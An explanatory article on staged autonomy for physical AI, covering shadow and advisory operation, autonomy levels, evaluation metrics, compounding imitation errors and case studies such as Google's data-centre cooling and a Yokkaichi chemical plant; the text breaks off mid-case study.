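# Staged autonomy for physical AI: observing and recommending before acting

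## What staged autonomy means for machines that act in the physical world

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that senses the physical world and acts on it through a machine, such as a robot, vehicle, drone or industrial plant controller. Staged autonomy is a method of bringing such a machine into service gradually. The people who run a site first let the machine observe while they do the work, then let it recommend actions, and later let it act with human approval or supervision. It acts alone only once its track record justifies that, and only within set limits.

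Researchers have no agreed definition of physical AI. *Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines it by a feedback loop. The system perceives its surroundings, keeps some internal account of how things there relate and what its actions will cause, acts through a physical interface, and uses the outcome to correct what it does next. It does not need a single body. The team counts the software that controlled plasma with magnets inside an experimental fusion machine, and would count a traffic system that adjusts its signal timing as it measures the flow. The boundary with ordinary automation is less clear. A fixed regulator that holds a tank at one temperature also runs on feedback, and the team treats the difference as a matter of how wide a range of conditions the system can handle.

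That unclear boundary matters for the adoption figures. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 directors and senior executives in 24 countries in August and September 2025. Of their companies, 58% used physical AI to at least a limited extent, including 18% that reported moderate use or more, and 80% expected to use it within two years. Deloitte names manufacturing, logistics and defence as the furthest ahead but gives no figure for any of them, and none of the three is a separate category in the sample. The totals are probably somewhat high, because every respondent came from an organisation that already used AI daily. The question also gave "robotics, automated machinery" as examples, so a factory with a twenty-year-old welding robot could truthfully answer yes. Deloitte sells advice on adopting AI, and gains if executives believe that their competitors have started.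 The percentages do not separate machines that act alone from machines that wait for a person's approval. Deloitte's observation that projects move much faster in factories and warehouses than in open surroundings is easier to accept, since a site owner can control a warehouse floor but not a street.

### One forklift through five stages

A hypothetical autonomous forklift in a warehouse shows what each stage involves. The forklift has cameras, laser scanners and a computer that can plan a route, line up the forks with a pallet and lift it. It also has a seat and steering wheel.

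At the observing stage, usually called shadow operation, a driver works the forklift exactly as before and remains the one who can stop it. The computer receives the sensor data and works out which pallet it would fetch, by what route and at what speed, but its output never reaches the motor, steering or mast, so a bad plan can't move the forklift. The computer's choices go into a log, and engineers later compare them with what the driver did.

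At the recommending stage, or advisory operation, a screen in the cab shows the plan: take the pallet from bay 14, go by aisle 3, slow down at the crossing. The driver can ignore the plan, and still decides what to do and moves and stops the load. The machine can now contribute to an accident, but only if the driver follows a bad suggestion without checking it enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

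When the forklift begins acting on approval, nobody sits in the driver's seat. It shows each move on an operator's tablet and stands still until the operator presses a button to approve it. Then it drives, lifts and sets down the pallet itself. The operator can stop it from the tablet, and the forklift's own scanner cuts the drive when something enters its path.

Under supervision, the forklift selects its next job and starts without waiting for a person to press a button. A supervisor, who may be watching several machines at once, can halt any of them or take over by remote control. But the supervisor has to notice trouble in time, whereas under approval nothing moved until a person agreed.

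At the last stage, the forklift acts alone within limits, and nobody watches it continuously. The warehouse's written limits are aisles 1 to 6, walking pace, pallets below a certain weight, and a dry floor. Within them, the forklift both makes the decisions and moves the load. Its scanner and a continuous check that it is still within the limits are mostly responsible for stopping it. Anyone nearby can also press the emergency button on the chassis, and the shift manager can take the machine out of service. If the floor is wet, the forklift parks and calls for a person.

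The same hardware and software version can run at all five stages. The warehouse changes only the machine's authority. Moving the machine to a stage with more authority is a promotion, and moving it back is a demotion. The argument for a promotion rests on the machine's track record, which is its logged operation, including failures and interventions. An intervention is any time a person corrected, overrode, stopped or took over from the machine. A machine doesn't have to reach the final stage. A forklift may stay at the recommending stage permanently, or it may act alone in the storage aisles but still need approval at the loading dock, where delivery drivers walk about.

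Some machines need approval for certain actions but not others, so deciding which stage they have reached requires a rule. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of software that runs computer services, offers a workable one, which sets a system's level by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. By that rule, a forklift that waits for approval before each lift is past the approval stage whenever it backs out of a blocked aisle unprompted.

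Autonomy ladders for software agents are mostly similar to those for physical machines. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes one that goes from observing to recommending, acting after approval, acting within set limits, and finally delegating to other agents. It has no separate level for acting while a person watches. A forklift warrants one, because it matters whether someone is there who can reach a stop button.

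### Ten levels and four functions

The idea that control can pass to a machine by degrees comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with equipment. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. At the time, divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and deaths among commercial divers in the North Sea were alarming. Nobody knew how to build a robot that could do one-off jobs on the seabed by itself, so the practical course was to give the computer part of the work and leave the planning to a person.

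Their scale of such divisions has ten levels. At level 1 the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 2 the computer lists the options, at level 3 it also suggests one, and at level 4 it selects one that the person may or may not carry out. At level 5 the computer carries out its selection if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person enough notice to stop it. From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in whether it tells the person always, on request, or only when its own rules call for it. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job.

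Most of the stages have a counterpart on the scale. Recommending covers levels 2 to 4, acting on approval is level 5, and acting under supervision is close to level 6. Shadow operation has no counterpart because the scale measures how the person and the computer share the work, and a computer in shadow operation does none of it and only produces evidence. Sheridan remarked in 2000, with some concern, that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he expected.

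A single scale also hides which part of a job the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. Applied to the forklift, the split gives this:

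| Stage | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing the action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | Driver, with the machine in parallel | Driver, with the machine in parallel | Driver | Driver |
| Recommending | Driver and machine | Driver and machine | Machine proposes, driver chooses | Driver |
| Acting on approval | Mostly machine | Mostly machine | Machine proposes, operator approves | Machine |
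| Acting under supervision | Machine | Machine | Machine, unless the supervisor overrides | Machine |
| Acting alone within limits | Machine | Machine | Machine, within limits that people set | Machine |

An advisory system and an acting one may detect the same pallets and run the same analysis. They differ in the last two columns, and execution is the first of the two to pass from person to machine. This transfer is easy to underrate because a person gives approval in both cases. A driver who carries out a suggestion keeps checking it along the way and can slow down if the load leans, whereas an operator who approves a move on a tablet judges the plan before anything has moved and has to notice a leaning load from outside.

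Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment in which people ran a simulated control task at several levels of automation, and the automation occasionally failed. Automating the execution of actions improved performance while the automation worked but made recovery worse when it failed. When person and computer generated the options jointly, performance was significantly worse than when either did so alone. The size of these effects may not carry over from a laboratory task to a job like driving a forklift. Still, the result for joint option generation is a reason to test the recommending stage instead of assuming that a person plus a machine must do better than the person did before.

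### What changes when the output is movement

Much of the current writing on degrees of autonomy concerns software, where mistakes can often be undone. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) set out five levels of permitted autonomy for AI agents at ExxonMobil, where they work. At the middle level, an agent may act if a person approves, if the step is reversible, or if some other safeguard limits the damage. They note that failures at this level become unwanted actions rather than bad advice. Reversibility depends heavily on the job, as they show by contrasting a coding agent's changes to a repository, which can be rolled back, with commands to an industrial chemical process, which cannot. The Shanghai team makes the same point about training and testing. A simulated run can restart from a saved state, but physical systems generally cannot be restored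 both exactly and easily. For example, resetting a machine does not undo the damage to a pallet that fell from the top rack or to whatever was under it. People therefore often cannot let physical AI act first and review the action afterwards, so they have to approve the movement before it happens.

A supervisor may also react too slowly to prevent harm. If the forklift travels at two metres a second and the supervisor needs a second and a half to notice a problem and press stop, the forklift covers three metres before the brakes begin to work. Even an attentive supervisor cannot protect someone who steps out from behind a rack two metres ahead. At half a metre a second, the forklift covers only 75 centimetres in the same time. The speed limit therefore partly determines whether supervision is useful, and the onboard scanner has to handle the fastest dangers. The computer must also work quickly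 enough, since a correct estimate of the pallet's position is useless if it arrives after the forks reach the pallet. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that governance has to rely more on real-time monitoring and containment and less on review after the event, because failures do harm at once and can take forms that nobody predicted.

Sites differ as well. A second warehouse may have a ramp, narrower aisles, shrink-wrap that reflects the lasers, or a shortcut that packing staff use at lunchtime. The machine's assumptions can be wrong there even when the software has no fault. The Shanghai team gives the example of an inaccurate friction model, which produces systematic errors. A forklift that has learned its braking distance on dry concrete may consistently misjudge it in a cold store. Months of good operation in one building are therefore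 some evidence of how the machine will perform in the next, but how much depends on what the two buildings have in common.

### What a machine can do and what it may do

Because of these differences, capability, or what a machine can do, should be kept separate from permission, or what it may do in a given place. Zheng and colleagues use a separate scale for each. An assessment of capability sets an upper limit on permission, and the organisation then chooses a level at or below that limit, based on the possible harm, whether people can reverse it, and who will answer for it. They point out that employers routinely treat staff this way, since a person may be able to do a task and still have to ask first. Separate scales also let the organisation demote a machine quickly, because it can withdraw permission without first having to show that the machine has become less capable.

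Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, apply the distinction to robots. They propose limiting each permission to one identified robot, one class of task and one site, so the same model could work with little supervision in a warehouse and much closer supervision in a care home. A good record in a controlled industrial setting would not count towards permission in a hospital, nor would a hospital record count in a private house. Their employer, Wybe Labs, wrote the certification and authorisation schemes that the paper recommends, and no standards body has adopted either. Even so, limiting permission by robot, class of task and site is sound, and the forklift example does the same.

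Eide and Holt describe capability as invariant and only permission as dependent on context. That cannot be quite right for a physical machine, because a forklift whose scanners fail on reflective wrap is less capable in a building that has the wrap. People reviewing a machine's track record at a site have to judge both how well it performs there and whether that is good enough, given who might get hurt. Engineers can measure the performance, but somebody has to decide whether it is good enough and take responsibility for that decision, even where a written promotion scheme supplies the thresholds.

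The best-known scale of autonomy classifies how a driving system is designed and doesn't set out stages it must pass through. The levels, published by the engineering standards body SAE International, run from 0, where the person does all the driving, to 5, where the system can drive anywhere a person could. Each level depends on the roles that the designers intend for the driver and the system. Under the 2018 edition, *J3016_201806*, a driver who neglects to watch the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. An earlier SAE summary, *Automated Driving*, calls the levels "descriptive rather than normative" and says they imply no order of market introduction, so a company may design for Level 4 without ever having sold a Level 2 car. The levels also don't include a recommending stage. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related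 to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes systems that only inform, alert or warn the driver, because they don't automate any part of the driving.

A stage applies to a machine in operation, and the machine can lose it if its record changes. The two scales can therefore describe the same vehicle very differently. A freight truck designed to drive itself on certain motorways, with no person needed as a fallback, is Level 4 even on its first test run, when an engineer sits at the wheel ready to take over. Its stage during that run is acting under supervision, and it may stay at that stage for years.

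## Observing: comparing the machine's choices with human ones

A machine can start building a track record in shadow operation, before it has moved anything. Suppose a forklift approaches a crossing where somebody has left a trolley. The computer uses live sensor readings to plan its response, which is to slow down and pass the trolley on the left, while the driver stops and pushes the trolley aside. The system logs the plan, the driver's action and what happened afterwards. Engineers then look for moments when the two choices differed and try to find out why.

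Some differences are machine errors, such as a route through a gap too narrow for the load, and some are human errors, such as clipping a rack that the planned route would have cleared. Many are harmless, such as choosing a different pallet of the same goods. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of driving software, reports that tests on recorded driving often penalise valid alternatives to what the human driver did, so a team that doesn't sort the differences this way will probably underrate its machine. The sorting needs people who know the work. They should also check a sample of the agreements, because the log shows a match even when the driver and the computer would both take a crossing too fast.

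The driver must not see the computer's plan, because a driver who sees it may follow it, which inflates the agreement between them and turns the trial into advisory operation. The computer must not drive any of the trips either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to software that learns from rewards, distinguishes passive shadow operation from A/B testing, in which the new controller handles a fraction of the real work. It puts shadow operation fourth of six steps, after tests on recorded cases, simulator stress tests and replay in a digital copy of the site, and before a limited live release.

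### What an agreement rate can hide

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of decisions in which the machine's choice matched the person's. Two hypothetical forklifts each log 10,000 decisions in shadow operation. In 60 of each forklift's decisions, someone is about to step into its path and the driver brakes. Forklift A's computer nearly always chooses the same pallet and route as the driver but would have braked in only 6 of the 60 cases. Forklift B's computer often chooses a different order of pallets but would have braked in all 60.

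| | Forklift A | Forklift B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches in 9,940 routine decisions | 9,894 | 9,540 |
| Matches in 60 decisions with a person near the path | 6 | 60 |
| Agreement rate | 99% | 96% |
| Agreement with each dangerous case counted 100 times | 66% | 97% |

If the warehouse used the plain rate, it would promote the wrong forklift. Weighting by severity corrects the order, but the weight of 100 is a judgement about how much worse it is to miss a person than to choose an odd pallet. With a weight of 10, forklift A still scores 94%, even though it would have driven at 54 people. It is safer to also report the dangerous cases separately and state how many there were, since 60 is a small sample.

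Average error can also be misleading when a robot arm's movements are compared with a human demonstration. When a gripper carries a bottle, its exact path through open air hardly matters, yet that part of the movement produces most of the measured difference from the demonstration. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) therefore counts errors only during the short intervals on which the task depends, and this score tracks real performance better than the average over the whole movement.

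If the action is a quantity, engineers also have to decide how close counts as a match. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) defines measures for software that sets cooling valves in hotels. One is the share of the software's settings that fall within 10 percentage points of the existing controller's. Another counts how many departures of 5 points or more go in the physically right direction, for instance opening the valve further when a room is too warm. The second measure is useful because the software can't improve on the existing controller if it always copies it.

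Sometimes a machine should decline to act. A forklift with a dirty lens, for example, should call a person instead of planning. Engineers can count how often it declined correctly and how often it declined unnecessarily. They also have to report how many decisions the agreement rate leaves out, since a machine that declines every hard case can score almost 100% on the rest. Being good at a task does not guarantee knowing when to decline it. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed published tests of AI agents that work with maps and satellite images. In one comparison of eight models, the model that did best on the solvable tasks, with 55%, rejected only 17% of the unsolvable ones, while another model rejected 90%.

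### The action that nobody tried

Even with better measures, shadow operation cannot reveal what would have happened if the machine had acted, because the log contains only the outcome of the driver's action. The driver at the crossing stopped, so nobody knows whether the forklift would have scraped the trolley if it had passed on the left. The same problem arises later, when engineers replay an intervention to judge whether it was needed.

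A simulator can supply an estimate, but the evidence is then only as good as the simulator. Ali and colleagues first built one from the hotel's records, in which open valves coincided with hot rooms because the old controller opened the valve when a room was hot. For some units, the simulator reproduced that pattern instead of the cooling that an open valve causes. For 26 of 45 units in a second hotel, simulated energy use fell as the valve opened, though it rose in the real data. The team corrected the energy figures with an added constraint and later dropped the simulator.

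The log also contains no complete trip driven by the machine. Each of the computer's plans starts from wherever the driver has put the forklift. If a plan would have drifted five centimetres towards the rack, the next reading doesn't include that drift, because the forklift followed the driver's steering instead. Even ten thousand logged decisions therefore show only the machine's first move from each position, not where its second move would have started.

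### How small errors compound

A machine that learns by copying an expert has a policy, a rule that turns what it senses into an action. Let ε be the probability that the policy makes a mistake at any one step, measured in the situations that the expert's own behaviour produces, and let T be the number of steps in the task. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the machine would make about εT of them per task. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the number can grow with the square of the task's length, up to T²ε.

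The reason is that the first mistake can put the machine in a situation the expert never encountered. The policy has had no examples of it, so its error rate there may be far above ε, and in the worst case every later action is wrong. A first mistake at step t has a probability of roughly ε and can spoil all the steps from t to T. Summing over t gives about εT²/2 expected mistakes. On a trip of 100 steps with an error rate of one in a thousand, isolated mistakes would average 0.1 per trip. A machine that never recovers from its first mistake would average about five, even though it agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time in shadow operation.

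This quadratic growth is a worst case. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that some tasks do show it, and gives a condition under which it disappears. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The extra cost of the machine's mistakes is then at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task when u is small. A forklift that drifts a little on an open floor can steer back, so u is small. If it pushes a fork through a pallet, later steering can't undo the damage. But ε is the error rate in situations that the machine's own actions bring about, and shadow operation never produces those situations.

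Their remedy, called DAgger, lets the learning machine act, records the situations it gets into, asks the expert what to do in each, and retrains the machine on all the data so far. They tried it on two video games, where a crash does no harm. Using DAgger at a warehouse would mean giving the machine some control, in a simulator or with a person ready to stop it, so the machine would no longer be in the observing stage. DAgger also doesn't help with every task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, being able to ask the expert questions gives no advantage over plain copying.

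*End-to-End Control of a Powered Knee-Ankle Prosthesis Towards Unified, Tuning-Free Assistance* (2026) reports the effect in a learned controller for an artificial leg. On recorded data, its ankle commands agreed closely with those of the reference controller, but they deviated substantially once the leg was in use, because small early deviations came back as input and grew. The knee commands differed from the reference in both settings, so a comparison on recorded data would have exposed the knee problem but missed the ankle problem. In *Offline accuracy is not enough* (2026), a study of simulated turbulent flow, a neural network estimated the flow accurately from wall sensors but became unstable when its estimates drove the control. Fixing this required an added constraint and two rounds of retraining on data from the running control loop.

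### Open-loop scores and closed-loop performance

A test is open-loop if the machine's output has no effect on what it senses next, and closed-loop if it does. Shadow operation is an open-loop test on live data, so it checks things that a recording may not, such as whether the computer keeps up and how well the sensors work in this particular building. Experiments that compare open-loop with closed-loop scores are the best guide to how far to trust a good shadow record as evidence of good decisions.

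*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that planners which predicted a human driver's path well tended to drive badly, and vice versa. The tests used nuPlan, a driving simulator built on 1,300 hours of real driving. One planner was a small neural network that saw its own recent motion and the centre line of its route but no other traffic. It scored 86 out of 100 for predicting the human's path (open-loop) and 54 for driving in the simulator (closed-loop). A rule-based planner scored 42 and 92. In one case, a rule-based planner chose a different lane from the human's, which ruined its open-loop score, but it stayed safely on the road. The network predicted the human's lane, then ran off the road as its errors built up.

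Dauner and colleagues then combined the two planners, using the network only to adjust the part of the path more than two seconds ahead. The simulated car's controller never uses that part. The open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84 while the driving score stayed at 92, so half of the new open-loop score came from changes that did not affect how the car drove.

Newer open-loop measures predict closed-loop driving better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for planners that other teams had tested both ways. Across seven planners, distance from the human path had no significant relation to closed-loop driving. A newer score, which checks the planned path for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving across eight planners. A correlation of 1 would mean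 that both tests ranked the planners in the same order. SafeDrive, one of the eight, had the best marks for avoiding collisions and came third in the open-loop ranking, but it came fifth in the closed-loop ranking because it drove so cautiously that it was penalized for slowness. The sample is small, and the closed-loop tests took place in a simulator. *DriveHierarchy* (2026), which tested models that combine vision and language, found weaker correlations with closed-loop driving of 0.66 for basic perception skills, 0.60 for piecing a scene together and 0.42 for higher-level reasoning.

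The most direct evidence from a real robot is discouraging. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compares the errors of several kinds of policy on human demonstrations not used in training with their results in 930 attempts on a low-cost robot arm. The task was to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, and in 96% of its attempts the arm never left its resting position. Comparison with the demonstrations could not detect this failure, because the person in them always started moving. Cutting the idle seconds from the start of the training demonstrations raised success from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70.

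A forklift with the same fault might look fine in shadow operation. The driver would set off a second or two after the computer first planned to stay still, and the computer's plans would then match the driver's actions again. The log would show only a brief disagreement, even though the forklift would have stood in the aisle all day if the computer had been in control.

Cowling's ranking of policies is flawed because the errors were measured over different lengths of time for different policies. In the same study, though, one policy's open-loop error on the demonstrations predicted success well among the attempts in which the arm did start. Results elsewhere vary with the task and the measure. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) found no correlation between the standard error measure and a robot's success at inserting an object it had already picked up. By contrast, *Demonstration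 Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* (2026) used recorded demonstrations to set a single controller gain, and got a value within 0.05 of the one obtained by letting the policy run. Recorded data may be enough to tune one number but still be a poor basis for choosing which machine to trust. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise treats open-loop driving scores as auxiliary evidence, because they cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover.

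### Shadow operation in cars, hotels and factories

Tesla gave an early public account of this method for cars in 2016, when it planned to let radar trigger the brakes without confirmation from the camera. The main danger was false alarms, since a soda can or an overhead sign can appear on radar as a large obstacle. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016) reprints Elon Musk's description of the plan. Each car would silently compare when it would have braked with what the driver did, and upload the result. If several cars passed an object safely, Tesla would add it to a list of things to ignore. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, the cars would begin to brake mildly, with the force rising to full strength when the estimated probability of a collision reached about 99.99%.

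Emergency braking suits shadow operation unusually well. If the system would have braked under a bridge but the driver passes safely without braking, engineers can tell from the log that braking was unnecessary. They can count false alarms directly this way, though they still have to estimate how many crashes the brakes would have prevented. A letter from Tesla quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International describes a much broader use, with self-driving features running in the background on hundreds of thousands of customers' cars without touching the controls. Steering and route choice don't allow the same direct check as braking. Neither text gives an agreement rate or a threshold for "rare", so they document a procedure more than a result.

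Since 19 September 2026, Ali and colleagues have run their controller in shadow operation on 104 cooling units in one hotel. Every five minutes it receives the readings and calculates a valve position, while the building's existing system still sets the valves. The team checked that none of the commands sent to the valves came from the new software. The controller's chosen valve positions followed room temperature in the right direction, with a correlation of 0.55. On the fan-coil units, a type it had not trained on, its choices swung between extremes instead of changing moderately. The fans on these units were also off in 23% of cycles, whereas the older records showed them as always on. The team cannot yet judge energy use because a meter needs repair.

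The shadow trial produced these useful findings without making any guest uncomfortable, but so far none of them has led to a unit being promoted. The software allows a unit to become active after at least five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 40%, or on an operator's order, and demotes it if the measured rate reaches 60%. A separate setting must also mark the unit as live before any command can reach its valve. Promotion has to rely on a prediction because the effect of a valve position that was never set can't be measured. The thresholds are very loose, which is tolerable only because the harm is mostly a room at the wrong temperature.

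Ali and colleagues say that shadow operation can show the controller is fit to take over, but only an active trial can show it does better than the old one. They estimate that, at a modest level of confidence, measuring a 10% energy saving would take about four weeks and measuring a 5% saving would take about four months.

In manufacturing, *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) gives the closest published example. It describes an "advisor mode" in which a controller calculates its advice at each step of a real past production batch, and the researchers compare that advice with what the plant did. They used past batches because live experiments were often infeasible, since quality limits are strict and raw material varies too much for any batch to be repeated exactly. Published shadow trials of factory robots seem to be rare. One likely reason is that the method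 needs a person or an existing controller already doing the job through the same controls. A car has a driver at the wheel and a valve has an older controller, but a person who packs boxes by hand produces no arm commands to compare with the computer's output.

### A proposed protocol for satellite images

In October 2026 Angelidis and colleagues proposed a staged readiness protocol that specifies what a shadow stage should contain. The protocol is for AI agents that turn satellite images into maps for emergency services, such as maps of flooded streets. These agents don't move anything themselves, but rescue teams may use the maps to decide where to go.

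| Stage | Setting | What the service measures | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Benchmark | Prepared tasks, some of them unanswerable | Accuracy, consistency over repeated runs, declining when it should, cost | Consistent results, and declining above the user's threshold |
| R2 Replay | Past emergencies | Agreement with the maps delivered at the time, validity of cited evidence, speed | Within the service's quality tolerance |
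| R3 Shadow | Live emergencies, with nothing released | Agreement with analysts, rate of useful declining, analysts' time saved | Results hold across types of event |
| R4 Supervised | Maps enter normal quality control | Rejections and effort spent on corrections | Few rejections over a set period |
| R5 Conditional | Low-consequence sub-tasks only | Continuous monitoring for drift | Permission ends on any drift |

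The first stage repeats each task five times, which is sensible because an agent that is right 90% of the time gets all five runs right only 59% of the time if the runs are independent. The shadow stage counts declining as a useful result when cloud covers the area or no satellite has passed since the disaster. Its condition for moving on is the part most worth copying for other machines, because a long run of good flood maps is weak evidence of how well an agent will map wildfires. The measure of analysts' time saved is less convincing, because the service can only estimate the saving unless analysts see the drafts, and seeing them means their agreement is no longer independent.

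The protocol is a proposal that leaves the emergency service to set every threshold. Angelidis and colleagues report that no agent has formally passed even the first stage, and that nobody has published a replay or shadow study of an agent. They conclude that current evidence supports only assistive roles.

Shadow operation should also be more informative for these agents than for a forklift. A wrong flood map does not change the next satellite image, so the agent can carry out its whole chain of steps in shadow, with the errors that build up along the way. In one benchmark that Angelidis and colleagues reanalysed, the best agent's accuracy was 7 percentage points below that of an expert sequence of steps on tasks of two or three steps, and 56 points below on tasks of eleven or more.

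## Recommending: advice to operators in process plants and data centres

Advisory operation can show where the machine's choices lead because operators sometimes carry them out, whereas in shadow operation nobody does. Process plants and data centres suit the advisory stage well, since operators there already do much of their work by typing numbers into a control system. Most of these numbers are setpoints, targets such as chilled water at 7°C that a simpler controller then tries to hold by adjusting a pump, valve or compressor.

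### A control loop with a person in it

Suppose a model reads a data centre's sensors and predicts that raising the chilled water from 6°C to 7°C would save energy without overheating the servers. The operator can accept this recommendation, edit it to 6.5°C or reject it. If the operator accepts or edits it, they enter the chosen value, the chiller brings the water to that temperature, and conditions in the server rooms change. The model's next readings include those changes, so its advice has affected what it senses, but only through the operator.

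Under closed-loop control, the model itself writes the setpoint into the control system, so it is now acting under supervision. The sensors, the model and the chiller can all stay the same. Google and the Japanese chemical plant described below both seem to have gone from advice to this stage without a period of acting on approval.

Closed-loop control can also be more or less direct. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, distinguishes software that suggests target values to operators, software that enters target values for existing controllers, and software that sets valve openings directly, with no ordinary controller between the model and the valve.

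The word "recommendation" does not always mean that a person reviews the output. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes software that gives "setpoint recommendations" to the cooling plants of two buildings. Once an operator turns on a switch, the building's control system accepts the recommendations without anyone reviewing them, which makes this closed-loop control.

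### From advice to control in Google's data centres

By 2014, Google was using a neural network to recommend efficiency improvements in its data centres, with people still in charge (Miller, 2014, *Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency*). Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then worked on a better version, training several sets of networks on past sensor data (Evans and Gao, 2016, *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*). One set predicted a data centre's energy efficiency. Two others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could avoid recommendations that would break an operating limit.

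The team measured efficiency by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. A PUE of 1.12 means 0.12 units of overhead for every unit used for computing. When the team turned the recommendations on at a live data centre, energy for cooling fell by up to 40% and the overhead fell by 15%, which would take a PUE of 1.12 to about 1.10. The published chart covers one "typical day", and Evans and Gao don't say how many days or sites they tested.

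Two years later, Google let the system apply its own settings at several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, attribute the idea to the operators. The operators had learned some better practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, says in MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers cool* that another reason was that automation allowed finer and more frequent adjustments, with fewer mistakes. Neither account mentions a threshold that the recommendations had to meet before Google gave the system control.

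Every five minutes, Google's new system sends readings from thousands of sensors to a model in the cloud. The model predicts the energy use of many possible combinations of settings and discards those that break the operators' safety limits or in which its confidence is low. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen settings against its own limits before applying them. If the AI breaks a limit, the control system automatically switches to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid a sudden change to the equipment. Rule-based control serves as a backup, and operators can end AI control at any time. Google also deliberately began with a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings.

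Gamble and Gao give no formula for the confidence check, but Luo and colleagues, who used a similar algorithm, do. They trained ten networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights. For each possible action, let μ be the average of the ten predictions for some limited quantity, σ their standard deviation, and u the upper limit. The action stays in consideration only if

μ + ασ ≤ u,

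where α sets the degree of caution and was 1 in their tests. Suppose the water must stay at or below 7.0°C and the networks predict 6.7°C on average. If σ is 0.2, the sum is 6.9 and the action passes. If σ is 0.5, the sum is 7.2 and the action drops out, even though the average prediction is the same. The check works through disagreement between the networks, so it gives little protection if all ten have learned the same mistake.

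Under direct control, the reported improvement grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. The 40% reported in 2016 doesn't show that advice worked better, because the two figures measure different things. The 30% refers to the energy needed per unit of cooling, compared with the sites' own history. Gamble and Gao credit the growth to more training data. Luo and colleagues also saw savings grow during one of their tests, and they list software fixes and cooler autumn weather as other possible causes. Either could also have contributed to the growth at Google.

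### Cooling since 2018

Google appears to have published no later savings figures for AI control of its own data centres. Its current web page *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives an average PUE of 1.09 across all its data centres in 2025 and doesn't mention AI control of cooling.

The best-documented successor is the system that Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, tested at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The old rule-based controller ran each cooling plant by default, and the AI took over only when an operator switched it on. Control returned automatically to the old controller if the AI broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or could not find a permitted action. DeepMind's team and Trane could each also turn the AI off, but only a person at Trane could turn it back on.

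Their comparison was much stricter than Google's earlier ones. For three months at each site, the AI and the old controller ran the plant on alternate days. The team excluded the two hours after each handover, so that one controller's effects did not count towards the other's result. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and demand for cooling. The AI used 13% less energy at the complex and 9% less at the university, and kept to the comfort limits about as often as the old controller. It saved less energy in hot weather with high demand, probably because equipment near full capacity leaves the controller few choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) fairly describes this as two field experiments, not a broad rollout.

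Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) describes the 2016 result as still the industry's best-known benchmark, and warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site can expect.

### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators used to manually adjust two valves that supply waste heat to a distillation column. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with almost the same boiling point. Operators had to keep the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible, because any shortfall is made up with steam, which costs money. A sudden change in the weather could upset this balance. Chai (2026), in *From Automation to Autonomy*, a presentation for Yokogawa, says that earlier attempts to automate the job with model-based and rule-based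 methods had failed.

Yokogawa and JSR, which then owned the plant, started their project in August 2020. They built a simulator from the plant's design information, and the software learned in it by trial and error, taking only 30 to 40 learning cycles according to Chai. They then used past operating data to check whether the software's control was stable and how it behaved when something went wrong. They repeated the check on live data, and also assessed whether product quality would stay within specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the software's instructions.

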